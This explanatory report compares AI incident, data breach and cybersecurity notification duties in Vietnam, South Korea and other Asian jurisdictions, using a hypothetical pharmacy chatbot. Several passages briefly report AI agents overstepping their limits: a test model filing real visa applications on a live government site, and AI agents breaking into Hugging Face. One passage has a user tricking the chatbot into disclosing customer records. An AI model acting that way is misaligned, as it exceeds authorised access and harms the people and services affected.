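# AI incident and data breach notification duties in Vietnam, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India

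## What makes an incident reportable, and who has to be told?

An incident notification duty legally requires an organisation to tell a regulator, and sometimes the people affected, when something goes wrong with its data, computer systems or products. The first such law for leaked personal data was California's, which took effect in 2003 (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023, *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*). The other US states followed, and the European Union has applied a general duty since 2018 under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Vietnam, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India have each written their own rules, some for leaked data and others for attacks on computer systems. These rules fit artificial intelligence awkwardly, because an AI system can injure someone without any data leaking or any server failing.

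A hypothetical online pharmacy puts an AI assistant on its website. In March, a visitor types a carefully worded request, and the assistant prints the names, addresses and prescriptions of 4,000 other customers. In June, it tells a customer to double a dose of blood thinner, and the customer ends up in hospital. The June incident exposes no records, and the software runs exactly as installed.

The March event is a personal data breach, meaning unauthorised access to, or disclosure, loss or alteration of, information about identifiable people. It may also be a cybersecurity incident, depending on how a particular law treats a system that an outsider has tricked without breaking. A cybersecurity incident is an event that damages or disrupts a network, an information system or its data, whether or not personal data is involved. The June event belongs to a newer category, the AI incident, and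 is neither a personal data breach nor a cybersecurity incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries that includes Japan and South Korea, has published a definition meant to work across borders. Perset and Aranda (2024), who wrote the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

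- injury or other damage to people's health, mental health included
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counting as harm to property

An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not done so, such as a near miss. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short companion to the paper, distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether the harm is actual or potential. Under these definitions, the June injury is plainly an AI incident. The March leak probably is too, because data protection law protects a fundamental right.

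Real cases can be harder to classify. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that none of the applications was processed and that the department said its systems were never compromised. The filings did not clearly harm anyone, so the episode looks closer to a hazard than to an incident. The OECD definitions are not binding, so each country can decide which of these events its own rules cover.

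### Three families of duty

Data protection law protects the people whom the data describes, so its regulator wants to know whose information was exposed and what could happen to them. Cybersecurity law protects systems, and through them public order and national security, so its regulator may want a report on a ransomware attack that did not affect customer records. Operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would harm national security or essential services, usually face the shortest deadlines under cybersecurity law. AI law is the newest of the three, and where it contains a reporting duty, the duty applies to harm that an AI system causes.

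These families overlap because they cover different aspects of the same event. If the visitor who extracted the pharmacy's records had also corrupted the order database, and a patient had then received the wrong medicine, the incident could involve the data protection authority, the cybersecurity agency and the ministry in charge of AI. Each would ask for different facts, and reporting to one generally does not satisfy the duty to report to the others.

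Who has to file depends on an organisation's role. Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. AI law tends to distinguish the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work, although the labels vary by statute. The pharmacy is both a controller and a deployer. The software firm that sells and hosts the assistant is its provider, and is also a processor if it stores the customer records. After the March leak, the pharmacy would normally report to the data protection regulator, and the software firm would report to the pharmacy. After the June injury, an AI law could place the first reporting duty on the software firm.

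Under the GDPR, a processor need only inform the controller of a breach, without undue delay. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues observe that customers lose time while the news is passed on, when they could have blocked a card or changed a password. They also give reasons for the arrangement. A processor may not know who the people in the data are, and those people may not recognise a letter from a company they have never dealt with.

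### The parts of a notification rule

Almost every notification rule has the same seven parts, though the details differ. The GDPR's rule is a convenient example because it is compact, but the GDPR has no special authority in the six Asian jurisdictions.

| Part | Meaning | The GDPR's version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The kind of occurrence the rule covers | A security failure that destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data |
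| Trigger | The condition that makes the event reportable, such as a number of people or a kind of harm | For the regulator, any breach unless a risk to people is unlikely; for individuals, only a likely high risk |
| Start of the clock | The moment from which the deadline runs | When the controller becomes aware of the breach; 72 hours to reach the regulator, where feasible |
| Recipient | Who receives the report | The national data protection authority and, for high risks, the people concerned |
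| Stages | One report or several | A first notice on incomplete facts, with details to follow |
| Content | What the report must contain | Nature of the breach, likely consequences and, where possible, the number of people |
| Penalty | What follows a failure to comply | Fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, for example for failing to document breaches |

An incident must be reported only if it meets the law's threshold, and even a serious, public incident of the kind the law covers can fall short. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that, according to California officials, the intrusion did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report under the state's law on incidents at large AI developers. OpenAI did notify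 the EU authorities.

Early facts about an incident are usually wrong or missing, so many rules require reporting in stages. The organisation first files a preliminary report with whatever it knows, and later a final report with a full account of the cause, effect and remedy. A deadline of a few hours is workable only if the first report can be incomplete.

### When the clock starts

Comparisons of notification laws tend to lead with the number of hours. The moment from which those hours run can make a larger difference.

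Suppose the pharmacy's monitoring software raises an alert at 09:00 on 1 March. Engineers confirm at 09:00 on 5 March that customer records left the system, and by 09:00 on 21 March the company has finished assessing how many people the leak affected and how badly. If the law allows 72 hours from detection, the report is due on 4 March, a day before the engineers confirm the breach. If it allows 24 hours from confirmation, the report is due on 6 March, two days later despite the shorter window. If it allows 72 hours from completed assessment, the report is due on 24 March, 20 days later than under the 72-hour rule that starts at detection.

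Companies have a reasonable case for the later starting points. *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (Data Protection Report, 2025), written by lawyers, argues that even weeks after discovering a breach, and with considerable resources, a business may not know its scope, the types of data involved or where the affected people live. It also doubts that shorter timelines improve notices. But a clock that starts only when the assessment is complete may encourage companies to assess slowly, and there is some evidence for this. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues report that US companies on average took the maximum time the law allowed before writing to the people affected. Legislators can limit the problem by capping the assessment period or accepting a preliminary report.

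Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) counts only 20 US states with a numeric deadline for telling consumers about a breach. Most state laws instead require notice "without unreasonable delay" or use similar words. California adopted a fixed 30-day deadline in 2025.

The starting point is even harder to determine for AI incidents that involve no leak. An intrusion leaves logs, but in the June case the pharmacy might first hear of the injury through a complaint weeks later, then argue for months about whether the assistant's advice caused it. If the deadline runs from detection, someone has to decide whether that means detecting the injury, the bad advice, or the link between them.

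### Why require notice at all

People who know about a leak can change a password, cancel a card or watch their accounts. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) found a significant rise in US identity theft after very large breaches once they allowed for a lag of one to two months in discovering the theft. A letter that arrives within days could therefore reach many victims before the fraud comes to light. The case for notifying people is weaker for medical records, which nobody can cancel, and weaker still for an injury that has already happened.

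Notification also helps people outside the company, because a regulator that receives several reports of the same weakness can warn others who have it. This reason also applies fairly well to AI, since thousands of deployers may run assistants built on a single model, and a dangerous answer given to one firm's customer can recur at another firm.

In theory, notification duties also push companies to spend more on preventing breaches, because disclosing them brings embarrassment, lawsuits and lost business. Some of the evidence supports this. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite a study by Raviv Murciani-Goroff of about 214,000 companies, in which firms with headquarters in California updated their web server software one to four weeks earlier than others after the state's notification law. They also cite work on the retailer Home Depot, which exposed the banking details of some 54 million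 customers in 2014. Most customers stayed, but the company spent about $300 million on its response. Customers leave less readily than the theory implies, and the cost of responding may be the stronger deterrent.

### Does notification reduce harm?

The main test comes from the United States, where states adopted their laws at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used those differences in timing to compare states with and without a law. They collected identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for all 50 states from 2002 to 2009 and grouped them into half-years, which gave 800 observations. In simplified form they estimated:

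log(identity theft) = β₀ + β₁ × (law in force) + controls + state effect + period effect + error

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the period effect accounts for nationwide changes over time. β₁ then measures the change in complaints after a state adopted a law, relative to states without one at the time. The controls included income, unemployment, laws that let consumers freeze their credit files, and complaints about other kinds of fraud. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a law.

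Romanosky and colleagues concluded that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. In an earlier version, they estimated 5.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 9.8 percent). When they used the number of complaints per 100,000 residents instead of its logarithm, the fall was about 4.1 percent and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than lenient ones.

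The result deserves some caution. The complaint data covers identity theft from every source, including lost wallets. Company breaches account for at most 35 percent of known cases, according to the published abstract, so a 6 percent fall in the total would mean that breach-related theft dropped by a sixth or more. That is a large effect to attribute to notification letters, which 44 percent of identity theft victims ignored in a survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite. Better corporate security might explain the rest, but they could not test this directly with their data.

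*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) re-examined the question with data up to 2020 and another method, synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, the method builds a weighted blend of states without it that closely matched the adopting state beforehand, then measures how much the two differ afterward. A basic duty to notify consumers was associated with a fall of about 5.6 percent in identity theft reports, close to the 2011 result. Requiring notice to a state regulator was associated with a fall of 9.6 percent, and setting any fixed time limit with a fall of 9.3 percent. Laws with no exemption for breaches that companies judged low-risk were associated with a 4.9 percent rise in reports.

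The regulator result is the most useful for Asia, where most rules centre on notifying an authority. The time-limit result is less certain. Its blended comparison matched the adopting states less closely overall than any other in the study, and an earlier analysis by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, found an effect in the opposite direction. Most of the limits were also 45, 60 or 90 days, so the finding has little bearing on deadlines counted in hours.

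Studies that count breaches instead of identity theft disagree about whether notification laws help. Greenwood and Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no decrease in misuse of the data over the longer term. Kim, Wang and Wu, in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024), found a significant reduction in breaches, and that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. Both teams compared states before and after adoption. Romanosky and colleagues had already warned that notification laws bring hidden breaches to light, so the count can rise while security improves.

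These studies suggest that breach notification has a modest benefit, which is somewhat larger when a regulator is told. They all concern American consumers and leaked data, and none tests a duty to report harm from an AI system.

### Laws and regulators in the six jurisdictions

Different bodies are responsible for these duties in each country. India has enacted a data protection law, but its breach duties are not yet in force.

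| Jurisdiction | Data protection | Cybersecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Personal Data Protection Law (2025); Ministry of Public Security | Cybersecurity Law (2025); Ministry of Public Security | Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025); Ministry of Science and Technology |
| China | Personal Information Protection Law (2021); Cyberspace Administration of China | Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) and incident reporting measures (2025); Cyberspace Administration and police | No general AI statute; narrower rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI |
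| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act; Personal Information Protection Commission | Network Act; Ministry of Science and ICT, Korea Internet & Security Agency | AI Basic Act (in force 2026); Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | Act on the Protection of Personal Information; Personal Information Protection Commission | Active cyber defence legislation (2025); National Cybersecurity Office and sector ministries | AI Promotion Act (2025); AI Strategy Headquarters in the Cabinet |
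| Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act (2012); Personal Data Protection Commission | Cybersecurity Act (2018); Cyber Security Agency | No AI statute; voluntary frameworks |
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023); Data Protection Board | Information Technology Act (2000) and 2022 directions; CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team | No AI statute; voluntary guidelines |

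## What does Vietnam require when an AI system causes serious harm?

Vietnam's first statute devoted to AI, the National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes a duty to report serious harm. The AI Law, as it is usually called, took effect on 1 March 2026. It states the duty in general terms and leaves the deadlines to the Government, which set them in Decree 142/2026, in force since 1 May. Reports of AI harm go to the Ministry of Science and Technology. If the same event also exposes personal data or damages a network, separate laws apply, and reports under them go to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

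### Which events count

Article 3(8) of the AI Law defines a serious incident as an event that occurs while an AI system is running and that "causes or is likely to cause" significant damage to people's lives, health, rights or property, to the environment, to public order or to cybersecurity. The definition also covers the disruption of critical information systems related to national security.

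An incident can meet this definition without a malfunction, a leak or an intruder. The pharmacy customer's hospital stay after the blood-thinner advice would probably count as significant damage to health. The law sets no threshold for "significant" in victims or money, so a company has to judge in the first hours whether, say, three days of dizziness is enough.

Article 19 of Decree 142 turns the definition into a list of consequences. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, a law firm's guide with the fullest account of the article, gives them as:

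- death or severe harm to health
- significant property damage, or severe disruption to an organisation's operations
- serious infringement of human rights, or of the lawful rights and interests of agencies, organisations or individuals
- severe disruption to public or essential services, or an impact on national security, social order and safety

The two lists overlap, but the decree omits environmental damage, which the law covers, and adds disruption to a single organisation. If an AI controller at a chemical plant polluted a river without hurting anyone, the pollution would be a serious incident under the law, but the company would have to classify it as harm to property or public safety to find a deadline in the decree.

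The duty to report incidents covers AI systems at every risk level, as the regional law firm Tilleke & Gibbins notes in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The AI Law classifies systems as high, medium or low risk, and many of its other obligations apply only to the upper tiers.

The law also covers foreign companies, though its scope is less clear than in an earlier draft. The October 2025 draft, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Quốc hội [National Assembly], 2025), extended to AI activities affecting users or organisations in Vietnam. The final text dropped those words and applies to foreign organisations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam". That should include a company that sells an assistant to a Vietnamese pharmacy, but it is less clear whether it includes one whose foreign website Vietnamese customers happen to use.

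### Is likely harm enough?

The phrase "likely to cause" would bring in near misses, which the OECD calls hazards, but English translations of Article 3(8) differ on how many would count. The version published by Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, the Government's online newspaper, refers to an event that "causes or poses a risk of causing significant harm". That wording is broader, because a one-in-fifty chance of killing a patient is a risk even though the death is not likely.

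Viet An Law's account of the decree, by contrast, mentions only events that cause one of the listed consequences. If the decree is that narrow, it covers less than the AI Law it implements, and in Vietnamese law a statute outranks a decree. The two can still be read together. Article 12(5) of the AI Law requires the Government to fit the reporting rules to the severity of the incident, so the Government may have kept the fixed deadlines for actual harm and left likely harm under the general duty to notify in Article 12. On that reading, a pharmacy that caught its AI assistant recommending a fatal dose before anyone took it would have to notify the authorities, but without a deadline counted in hours.

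The decree goes further for deployers of high-risk systems. Under Article 15(6), they must notify both the provider and the authorities when there is a risk of serious damage, even if none has occurred. Nam Dương describes this rule in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, an answer to a reader's question in the newspaper *Lao Động*. For everyone else, the statute also points toward reporting such risks, so a company that doesn't report a near miss is relying on the decree over the statute, which outranks it.

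### Who has to act, and who files

When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to urgently repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities at the same time. Deployers and users must record the incident, give timely notice of it and cooperate in the remedy. Developers are those who build, train or fine-tune a system and control its methods, data or parameters. Users are those who interact with the system directly or rely on its output.

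Under a literal reading of the law, the customer who asked about a blood thinner is a user and must report the incident. Article 14(3) is more realistic for high-risk systems, since it requires users only to tell the deployer.

Decree 142 puts the formal report on businesses, but law firms describe the arrangement differently:

- Viet An Law has the provider filing, with the deployer taking over if nobody can reach the provider.
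- Tilleke & Gibbins write that providers and deployers must both submit reports.
- VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) mentions only providers.

Viet An Law's version is the most specific and probably the most accurate. It offers deployers little reassurance, because Article 12 requires them to give notice of a serious incident regardless of how the decree handles the form. A pharmacy that emails an overseas supplier and waits for a reply could also run out of time to report before it concludes that the supplier is unreachable.

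The pharmacy may be the provider. Under Article 3(4), provider status depends on whose name or brand the system carries, even if a third party developed it. If the assistant carries the pharmacy's name, the pharmacy has a provider's duties, including the duty to suspend or recall a system it may be unable to change. The supply contract is then important because it determines whether the pharmacy can get the model switched off at night.

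To keep foreign providers reachable, the AI Law requires those with high-risk systems to have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system must also be certified before use, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins observe that Decree 142 does not clarify how the representative rule applies to services sold across borders. Providers of medium- and low-risk systems have no such obligation, and deployers are most likely to end up filing the incident report in these cases.

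### The deadlines

Article 19 of the decree requires a preliminary report within 72 hours for an emergency or a loss of control over the system, and within five working days for any other serious incident. The results of the remedial work are due within 15 days of the preliminary report. The company must also preserve the relevant logs and data, according to Tilleke & Gibbins.

The 72-hour deadline counts weekends and public holidays, while the five-working-day deadline does not. If a provider confirms an incident at 16:00 on a Friday, the 72 hours end at 16:00 on Monday, but the five working days end on the following Friday. Lunar New Year, when offices in Vietnam close for about a week, extends only the working-day deadline.

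Neither the AI Law's definitions nor the published summaries explain what makes an incident an emergency. A self-driving shuttle that ignores its operator has clearly escaped control. The blood-thinner case is less obvious. One patient is already in hospital, but the model may be giving others the same advice until somebody stops it, which is a good reason to treat the case as urgent. VCI Legal's summary omits the five-day category and gives a flat 72 hours, so a company relying on it would report early, which would do the company little harm.

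The sources disagree more seriously about when the deadlines start to run. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026), a report by a regulatory news service, counts the 72 hours from discovery, while Viet An Law counts both deadlines from confirmation. Confirmation is the more probable reading, because Viet An Law also says that a company must confirm the incident as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a complete investigation. That rule would matter only if the deadlines ran from confirmation.

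That rule also narrows the difference between the two readings. A company cannot delay confirmation for a month while its lawyers argue about causation, but it can probably take a few days to check that the patient exists, took the extra dose and acted on the assistant's advice. Whether a report was late would depend on what counts as "enough" information, and a company can avoid that dispute by counting the reporting period from discovery.

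The Government opened a draft decree for comment on 9 February 2026 and adopted the final version on 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. MLex reported that the final version relaxed the reporting timelines in earlier drafts. It also reported that the text was released on 7 May, six days after the decree took effect, so companies were briefly subject to the deadlines before they could read them.

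Under the decree, reporting an incident does not by default amount to admitting fault or legal liability, which removes one reason to delay. This protection is limited, because liability for AI harm in Vietnam does not always depend on fault. Under Article 29(2) of the AI Law, if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone managed, operated and used it correctly, the deployer must still compensate the victim. The deployer can then recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to this. For such a deployer, reporting that the system caused the injury is damaging even if the report admits no fault.

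### The separate duty for personal data

Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law has applied since 1 January 2026. Article 23 gives a controller 72 hours from discovery to notify the Ministry of Public Security's specialised data protection agency. A processor that discovers the problem must tell the controller.

In Vietnam, the trigger is a violation of the data protection rules that may harm national defence, national security or public order, or may infringe a person's life, health, honour, dignity or property. In most countries, it is a breach of security, as under the GDPR. Under Vietnam's rule, a leak can qualify, and so can misuse without a leak. Suppose the software firm, without any legal basis, trained its next model on the pharmacy's prescription records, and the pharmacy found out. The pharmacy may have 72 hours to report it, even though no outsider has seen the records. Misuse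 could matter more than leaks to AI developers, because they handle personal data in bulk for purposes that the people concerned seldom foresaw.

Notifying under Article 23 also puts the company in an awkward position. The decree on AI incidents does not treat a report as an admission, but an Article 23 notice necessarily states that somebody has broken the data protection rules, and it goes to the ministry in charge of the police. A controller can comfortably report an outside attacker, but if the violation happened in its own training pipeline, it will want legal advice before notifying, and the 72-hour deadline keeps running in the meantime.

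Decree 356/2025, the Government's *Nghị định quy định chi tiết một số điều và biện pháp*, implements, among other provisions, the final clause of Article 23 of the law and the rule on biometric data in Article 31. Article 28 of the decree covers notice to the authorities, and Article 29 covers notice to the people affected when location or biometric data is involved.

It makes sense for the rule to cover location and biometric data, because location data can lead someone to a person's home and a stolen fingerprint cannot be changed. But the rule leaves out the pharmacy's customers. The law defines location data as data from positioning technology, which excludes the postal addresses in the March leak, and prescriptions are not biometric data. The ministry would learn of the leak under Article 23, but Article 29 would not require the pharmacy to tell any of the 4,000 customers that strangers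 can now look up their medicines. Article 29 would apply much more often to AI systems that recognise faces or track delivery riders.

### Attacks on networks, and the third report

On 1 July 2026, the 2025 Cybersecurity Law replaced separate statutes on cybersecurity and network information security. That law and Article 9 of Decree 333/2026 set out the duties for cybersecurity incidents. The Ministry of Public Security is also in charge of these incidents. It took over network information security from the former Ministry of Information and Communications in 2025, so two of the three kinds of report now go to it.

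The June overdose damaged no network, so it would not concern the cybersecurity officials. The March leak is harder to classify. The visitor's request damaged no server and bypassed no password, but the system's data reached someone who had no right to it, and the AI Law lists damage to cybersecurity among the harms that make an AI incident serious. A cautious company would treat the leak as a cybersecurity incident too.

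According to Tilleke & Gibbins, a company must also meet any reporting duties that an AI incident triggers under cybersecurity, personal data or sector-specific rules. The Government lets a company use an impact assessment prepared under the data protection rules in place of the AI risk classification file, or combine the two, but it created no similar option for incident reporting.

| | AI incident | Personal data violation |
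|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Law, Article 12; Decree 142/2026, Article 19 | Personal Data Protection Law, Article 23; Decree 356/2025, Articles 28 and 29 |
| Trigger | Serious harm, and under the law also likely serious harm | A violation of the data rules that may cause specified harms |
| Who files | Provider, or the deployer if the provider is unreachable | Controller |
| Recipient | Ministry of Science and Technology, through the AI portal | Ministry of Public Security |
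| First deadline | 72 hours if urgent or out of control, otherwise five working days | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Confirmation, according to Viet An Law; discovery, according to MLex | Discovery |
| Follow-up | Within 15 days of the first report | Not a fixed stage in Article 23 |
| Notice to individuals | None in Article 12 | People whose location or biometric data is involved |

A single event can trigger all of these duties. Suppose the visitor who extracted the pharmacy's records also altered the order database, and a patient received the wrong medicine. The pharmacy discovers the leak at 09:00 on a Monday. At 09:00 on Wednesday, the software firm, which is the provider, confirms that the altered orders passed through its assistant and put the patient in hospital.

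The pharmacy's data notice is due at the Ministry of Public Security by 09:00 on Thursday. The software firm's report is due at the Ministry of Science and Technology by 09:00 on Saturday if the incident is urgent, and otherwise by the following Wednesday. If MLex is right that the deadline runs from discovery, and the firm learned of the problem on Monday as the pharmacy did, the urgent report would be due on Thursday morning. The altered database also requires a separate report under the cybersecurity rules, which set their own deadlines.

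The two companies will therefore describe the same event to two ministries, using different evidence and at different stages of understanding it. The pharmacy may report on Thursday that the damage was limited to data, and the software firm may report an injury on Saturday. Both would be reporting honestly, but an inspector who compares the files will ask why they differ. Article 28 of the AI Law lets inspectors demand technical files, logs and training data to find the cause of an incident and determine who was responsible, so the companies would benefit from agreeing on a common chronology before the first filing.

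### Is the portal working?

Under Article 12(4), companies report AI incidents through a single online portal run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. The portal was not available in the first months of the law. VCI Legal described it as still in preparation on 12 May 2026. On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that it had not launched and that no formal alternative for submissions had been announced, although the decree had transitional provisions for this period.

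Vietnam's one-stop AI portal opened on 28 August 2026. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo chính thức* (2026) lists a function for reporting serious incidents, alongside risk notifications, system registration and applications for supervised testing. The decree's 72-hour reporting deadline had by then been in force for almost four months without the channel that the law prescribed for meeting it.

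The delay also affected older systems. According to Viet An Law, organisations with AI systems already operating before 1 March had to submit a notice and a transition plan through the portal before 30 June, about two months before the portal existed.

Article 35 gives providers and deployers of AI systems already running on 1 March 2026 a grace period of 12 months to meet the law's obligations, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. These periods end on 1 March and 1 September 2027. Systems launched after 1 March 2026 have no grace period. Article 35 does not treat incident reporting separately from the other obligations, so the provider of a health assistant launched in 2025 could argue in December 2026 that it does not yet have to report an injury. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the authorities can order such a system to stop if they find that it poses a risk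 of serious damage, and they are more likely to do so if they learn of an injury from a hospital rather than from the company.

The AI Law excludes activities that serve only national defence, security or cryptographic work, so systems used only for these purposes will not appear on the portal. VietQ's *Thiết lập cổng dữ liệu quốc gia, phát triển hệ sinh thái* (2026) reports that internal systems of Communist Party bodies and political organisations are also exempt from notification and registration on the portal.

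The public may learn little about incident reports. Under Article 8, the portal publishes information on AI systems, the results of conformity assessments (checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements) and enforcement outcomes. The portal also receives incident reports, but Article 8 does not list them for publication. The public would learn of an injury mainly if the authorities inspected the company, since Article 28 requires them to publish inspection conclusions and penalty decisions.

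### The high-risk list

A provider whose system is high-risk has to keep operating logs and technical files, which make a report easier to write, and the deployer has the stricter duties on near misses and compensation. The Prime Minister's office settled which systems these are in the middle of 2026, in Decision 33/2026. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) sets out the list, which covers six fields:

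- **Education:** systems that grade or rank learners automatically, monitor their behaviour, or supply self-study material from uncontrolled data sources
- **Ethnic and religious affairs:** systems that score applications for benefits, verify information or approve and refuse registrations
- **Health:** AI-assisted surgery and surgical robots
- **Banking:** systems that carry out electronic transactions or decide on credit automatically
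- **Legal proceedings:** large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases
- **Transport:** 31 systems, which Báo Xây dựng's *31 hệ thống AI lĩnh vực giao thông vận tải thuộc nhóm* (2026) describes as ranging from the control of autonomous vehicles to traffic signals and essential infrastructure

The health entry is short. It does not cover chatbots that give advice on medicines, or software that reads scans or ranks patients by urgency. The pharmacy's assistant is therefore not high-risk, although it put someone in hospital, and neither the near-miss duty in Article 15 of the decree nor the no-fault compensation rule applies to its deployer. Tilleke & Gibbins note that the decree requires a provider to review a system's classification when a serious incident reveals a higher level of risk. But VCI Legal and MLex both describe the high-risk category as tied to the Prime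 Minister's list, so a review after an incident in an unlisted field may be unable to reclassify the system as high-risk until the list changes.

Because the reporting duty applies at every risk level, reports about unlisted systems are one of the few ways the ministry can discover gaps in the list.

### What happens to a company that does not report

The AI Law contains no schedule of fines. Article 29 provides for administrative penalties or criminal liability, depending on how serious the violation is, and requires the Government to set out the administrative penalties. The most immediate sanction is in Article 12(3), which allows the authorities to make a company suspend, recall or re-evaluate the system. For a firm with a single AI product, this would do more harm than most fines.

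Fines are more clearly defined for personal data violations. Article 8 of the Personal Data Protection Law caps them at 3 billion dong (roughly $115,000) for most violations, with higher, revenue-based caps for selling personal data and for unlawful transfers abroad. A late notice under Article 23 would fall under the 3 billion dong cap. That is much lower than the GDPR's €10 million and is unlikely to determine whether a large multinational reports a breach.

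The Government issued another decree on data penalties, Decree 363/2026, on 19 September 2026. *'Bước chuyển tư duy' về dữ liệu* (2026), in the state news agency's newspaper, Báo Tin Tức, presents it as a shift from protecting data to governing it as a resource. The fines are modest. Headlines collected in Báo Mới's *Nghị định số 363/2026/NĐ-CP* give a maximum of 120 million dong, about $4,600, for collecting data in a way that leaks sensitive or private information. Deliberately giving the authorities false data, or withholding it from them, carries a fine of 40 to 60 million dong, about $1,500 to $2,300. This fine could apply to a company that lies to an inspector about an AI incident.

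## Does South Korea's AI law add a reporting duty to its data leak rules?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI systems to prepare for safety incidents and report those preparations to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. The ministry's guidelines set a 24-hour deadline, as does a rule it drafted in August 2026, but the guidelines are not binding and the draft was apparently still pending in November. For nearly every other company, an AI failure is reportable only under two older laws, which apply if it leaks personal data or involves an attack on a computer system.

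### Leaks of personal data

Under Article 34 of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), a company that learns of a leak has 72 hours to tell the people affected. It has the same 72 hours to report to the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), or to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a state agency that takes such reports. Individuals must receive notice of every leak, even one that concerns a single person. The report to the regulator has narrower triggers, which are in Article 40 of the Act's enforcement decree. A company must report a leak if any of these is true:

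- it involves 1,000 or more people
- it includes sensitive information, such as health records, or official identifiers, such as resident registration numbers
- an outsider obtained the data through illegal access to the company's systems

A company must therefore report a leak of even one health record, or a hack that exposes one customer's address. It need not report if it has traced the data and recovered or deleted it, making harm much less likely.

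Some summaries still give the limits that applied until September 2023, which were 24 hours for online businesses and five days for everyone else. The PIPC applied the 24-hour limit when it fined OpenAI that year for reporting a ChatGPT leak late.

The pharmacy's March leak would be reportable on two grounds, because it involved 4,000 people and included their prescriptions. The pharmacy would also have to notify all 4,000, whereas Vietnam's rule on telling individuals would not cover them. According to Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a Korean notice must explain, among other things, what people can do to limit the damage, what the company is doing to fix the problem and compensate them, and which department they can contact.

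A company that discovers more victims after its first report has to report them too. The convenience store and home shopping company GS Retail reported a leak, then learned that it affected another 1,599 people and did not tell the authorities within 72 hours. The PIPC found no good reason for the delay and fined the company 3 million won (about $2,000) for it. Such later discoveries are common when an AI system has been answering questions from a customer database for months.

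### Intrusions

The Network Act covers attacks on computer systems. Article 48-3 applies to providers of information and communications services, which include telephone companies and almost any business that runs a website or app for profit. A provider must report an intrusion (an attack by hacking, malware, denial of service or similar methods) to the Ministry of Science and ICT or to KISA within 24 hours of learning of it. This limit, set by Article 58-2 of the enforcement decree, has applied since August 2024. The first report must give the time, cause and damage as far as the provider knows them, and the provider must report further facts within 24 hours of confirming them.

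KISA can receive both intrusion and leak reports, but neither replaces the other. A company that discovers a hack and a leak at 09:00 on a Monday must report the intrusion by 09:00 on Tuesday, then report the leak and notify its customers by 09:00 on Thursday.

As in Vietnam, it is unclear whether the March leak counts as an attack. The Act's definition of an intrusion dates from when attackers used viruses and mail bombs, but a regulator could reasonably treat a deliberate attempt to trick the assistant as hacking. The pharmacy would have little to gain from arguing otherwise, since it has to report the leak anyway. Neither law would require a report of the June overdose.

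KISA counted 2,383 intrusions in 2025, up 26.3 percent from 1,887 in 2024, according to *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a policy paper by the government's AI strategy council (국가인공지능전략위원회). Some of that increase may reflect more reporting, since 2025 was the first full year of the 24-hour rule. The paper highlights three large incidents from 2025, at the telephone companies SK Telecom (April) and KT (September) and the online retailer Coupang (November).

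### SK Telecom and Coupang

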